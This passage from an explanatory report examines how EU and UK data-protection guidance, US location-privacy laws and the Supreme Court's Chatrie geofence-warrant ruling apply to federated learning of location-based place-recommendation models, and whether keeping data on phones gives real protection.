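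The report's recommendation to use secure aggregation is also hard to combine with its suggestion to inspect individual updates for signs of false data sent to sabotage the model. An operator that wants to do both needs a way to check updates without reading them.

British guidance is similar. *Federated learning*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warns that locally trained models can still contain personal information. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) advises operators to consider attackers who see gradients, follow a model's changes over time, observe a single phone's update or manipulate the model. Experiments have demonstrated each of these attacks on location models or other data.

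### When a finished model counts as personal data

Under EDPB Opinion 28/2024, a model is not automatically anonymous because it contains only weights. It is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about the people in its training data and the chance of obtaining such data by querying it are both insignificant. Both conditions apply to every person in the training data, so a low average risk is not enough if the model has memorised data about a few people with unusual visits or very regular routines.

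The opinion puts models designed to provide personal data about people in their training data in a separate category, which cannot be anonymous. The place recommenders that Cai and colleagues attacked come close to this category, because anyone who enters a user's number gets predictions based partly on that user's own visits. The operator of a system like PMF, which keeps the personal part of the model on the phone, has a better argument that the shared part falls outside the category.

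The 2026 guidelines suggest testing whether an inference comes from one person's data by repeating it with a version of the model made without that person's record. Suppose a model gives Ines's clinic an 18% chance of being her next stop. If a model trained on everyone else's data also gives about 18%, the prediction comes from general patterns. If it gives only 2%, the first model has learned something from her data.

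The membership attack with shadow models makes almost the same comparison as the legal test, but removes only one visit or one trajectory. The guidelines define a record as all the data known to relate to one individual, so the legal test removes Ines's entire history. User-level differential privacy therefore fits the test much better than visit-level protection. Neither document sets an acceptable epsilon, and the opinion mentions differential privacy only as one factor for regulators to consider.

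Whether an attack counts as successful also depends on how confident the attacker can be in the result. In one example from the EDPB's draft, someone guesses the salary of every employee in a large organisation and gets one right, but cannot tell which. The EDPB does not count this as a successful attack. Diana and colleagues' attack on gradients can confirm which of the records it recovers are real, so it is important legally as well as technically.

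Regulators may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one. Participating phones receive copies of a federated model, so if anyone can install the app, its operator should probably test the model as if it were public. Passing the tests would show only that the model resists the attacks the operator tried, as the EDPB points out.

These rules may change. The European Commission has proposed reforms, called the Digital Omnibus, that would make the definition of personal data depend on whether a specific organisation can identify someone by the means it is likely to use, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers in February to reject this change, saying it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. In October the member states agreed to keep the existing definition in their negotiating position, according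 to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Public consultation on the anonymisation guidelines ran until 30 October 2026, according to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping and Blockchain* (2026).

### US rules on precise location

In the United States, the FTC and state laws provide much of the protection against companies that misuse location data. In 2024 the FTC barred X-Mode from selling data about sensitive places such as clinics and places of worship. It also ordered the company to delete its old location data and any products made from it, unless people consented or the company removed what made the data identifying or sensitive. A similar order could require a company to destroy a model trained on unlawfully obtained location data.

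State laws often define "precise" location data by distance. California covers data used to locate someone within an area no larger than a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet (564 metres). Virginia uses a radius of 1,750 feet (533 metres). The 500-metre squares in YJMob100K are smaller than either circle, so similar data from an identifiable phone could count as precise. Maryland and Oregon go further and ban the sale of precise location data, Maryland since 2025 and Oregon since 2026.

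These definitions suit coordinates better than model updates. California's definition covers data that a company uses, or intends to use, to locate someone, and an operator could argue that it uses updates only to improve a model. Virginia's definition requires the data to identify a location directly, but an update may reveal one only after some calculation. An update could still count as ordinary personal information. Since 2025, California's law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, which could include a place recommender.

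Since April 2025, the Justice Department has enforced a stricter rule, aimed at national security, that restricts transfers of precise location data from more than 1,000 US devices to countries such as China and Russia, even if the data is anonymised or encrypted. The rule therefore avoids the difficult question of whether anyone can identify the people in the data, but whether it covers an update still depends on whether the update counts as location data.

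### Police demands after *Chatrie*

Police can demand location data that a company has already collected. The main US decision on this is *Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court issued on 29 June 2026. It concerned a geofence warrant, which covers a company's data on every phone in a certain area at a certain time.

After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained such a warrant and sent it to Google. The search had three steps:

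1. Google provided locations without names for every phone it had recorded within 150 metres of the building, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after.
2. Police narrowed the list and obtained two hours of movements for the phones that remained, including movements outside the circle.
3. Police narrowed it again, and Google identified the last few users.

Macdonald (2026) reports in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* that the first step returned 19 users and the last identified three, including Okello Chatrie. By the second step, the lack of names gave users little protection because Google recorded a location about every two minutes. Two hours of data could include about 60 points, and four were enough to single out most people in de Montjoye and colleagues' phone records.

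The U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that obtaining this data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. It had reached the same conclusion about records from mobile phone masts in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018. Google's data was more revealing because it located a phone to within about 20 metres, about 720 times a day, compared with 101 times a day for the mast records. The government argued that obtaining data covering only a short period should not count as a search, and that users had voluntarily shared their locations with Google. The Court rejected both arguments.

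The ruling does not prohibit geofence warrants, and the Court left a lower court to decide whether this one was valid. Judges approve the great majority of warrant applications, as the computer scientist Jason Hong told Macdonald. Police can also buy location data. *Chatrie* concerned a demand to Google, so it does not settle whether police need a warrant to do so.

Stored updates could make a similar search possible. Suppose someone robs the pharmacy next to Ines's clinic, and an operator has kept hourly updates from every phone. Police could ask which accounts had changed the row for the pharmacy or for places next to it during the hour of the robbery. The answer might include Ines, who was only seeing her doctor. If the operator had used secure aggregation, it could not tell which phones had changed those rows.

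The reasoning in *Chatrie* would probably protect individual updates too, although the Court has not considered them. In *Carpenter*, the Court repeated its earlier view that police must follow the rules on searches even when they have to infer the information they want, so they probably could not avoid those rules by arguing that an update is a list of numbers and not a location. Users also have less reason to think they are sharing their location when an app sends an update than when it sends coordinates.

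However, the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so it would not stop an employee, a data broker or a neighbouring phone from analysing the same update.

### Real protection or false assurance

Supporters of federated learning can cite the cases in which companies held raw records. Hackers were able to steal Gravy Analytics' data because the company had gathered it in one place. The EDPS and AEPD argue that without central storage, a single breach is very unlikely to expose all the training data. They also consider sharing updates less risky than sharing full datasets. Google has reduced a similar risk without federated training by moving much of its Location History onto users' phones. Macdonald reports that this could make geofence searches much harder.

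But that benefit depends on what the operator keeps. If it stores every update from a model with a place table, along with account names, it has a database of visits in another format. Deleting individual updates promptly or using secure aggregation reduces this risk.

Critics mainly worry that people may treat "the data never leaves your phone" as a guarantee that nobody can learn where they have been. Users might let a model train on clinic visits that they would never upload. An operator that wrongly classed updates as anonymous might also keep them indefinitely, share them with other companies and ignore requests to delete them. The EDPB says companies should not describe data as anonymous if people are still identifiable.

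Whether federated training makes people safer depends partly on what the company would otherwise have done. If it would have collected everyone's full location history, sending protected updates instead is a substantial improvement. If it would have collected nothing, federated training creates a new way for locations to leak. If the company already stores the same people's raw locations for maps or advertising, training one more model on their phones does little to protect them.
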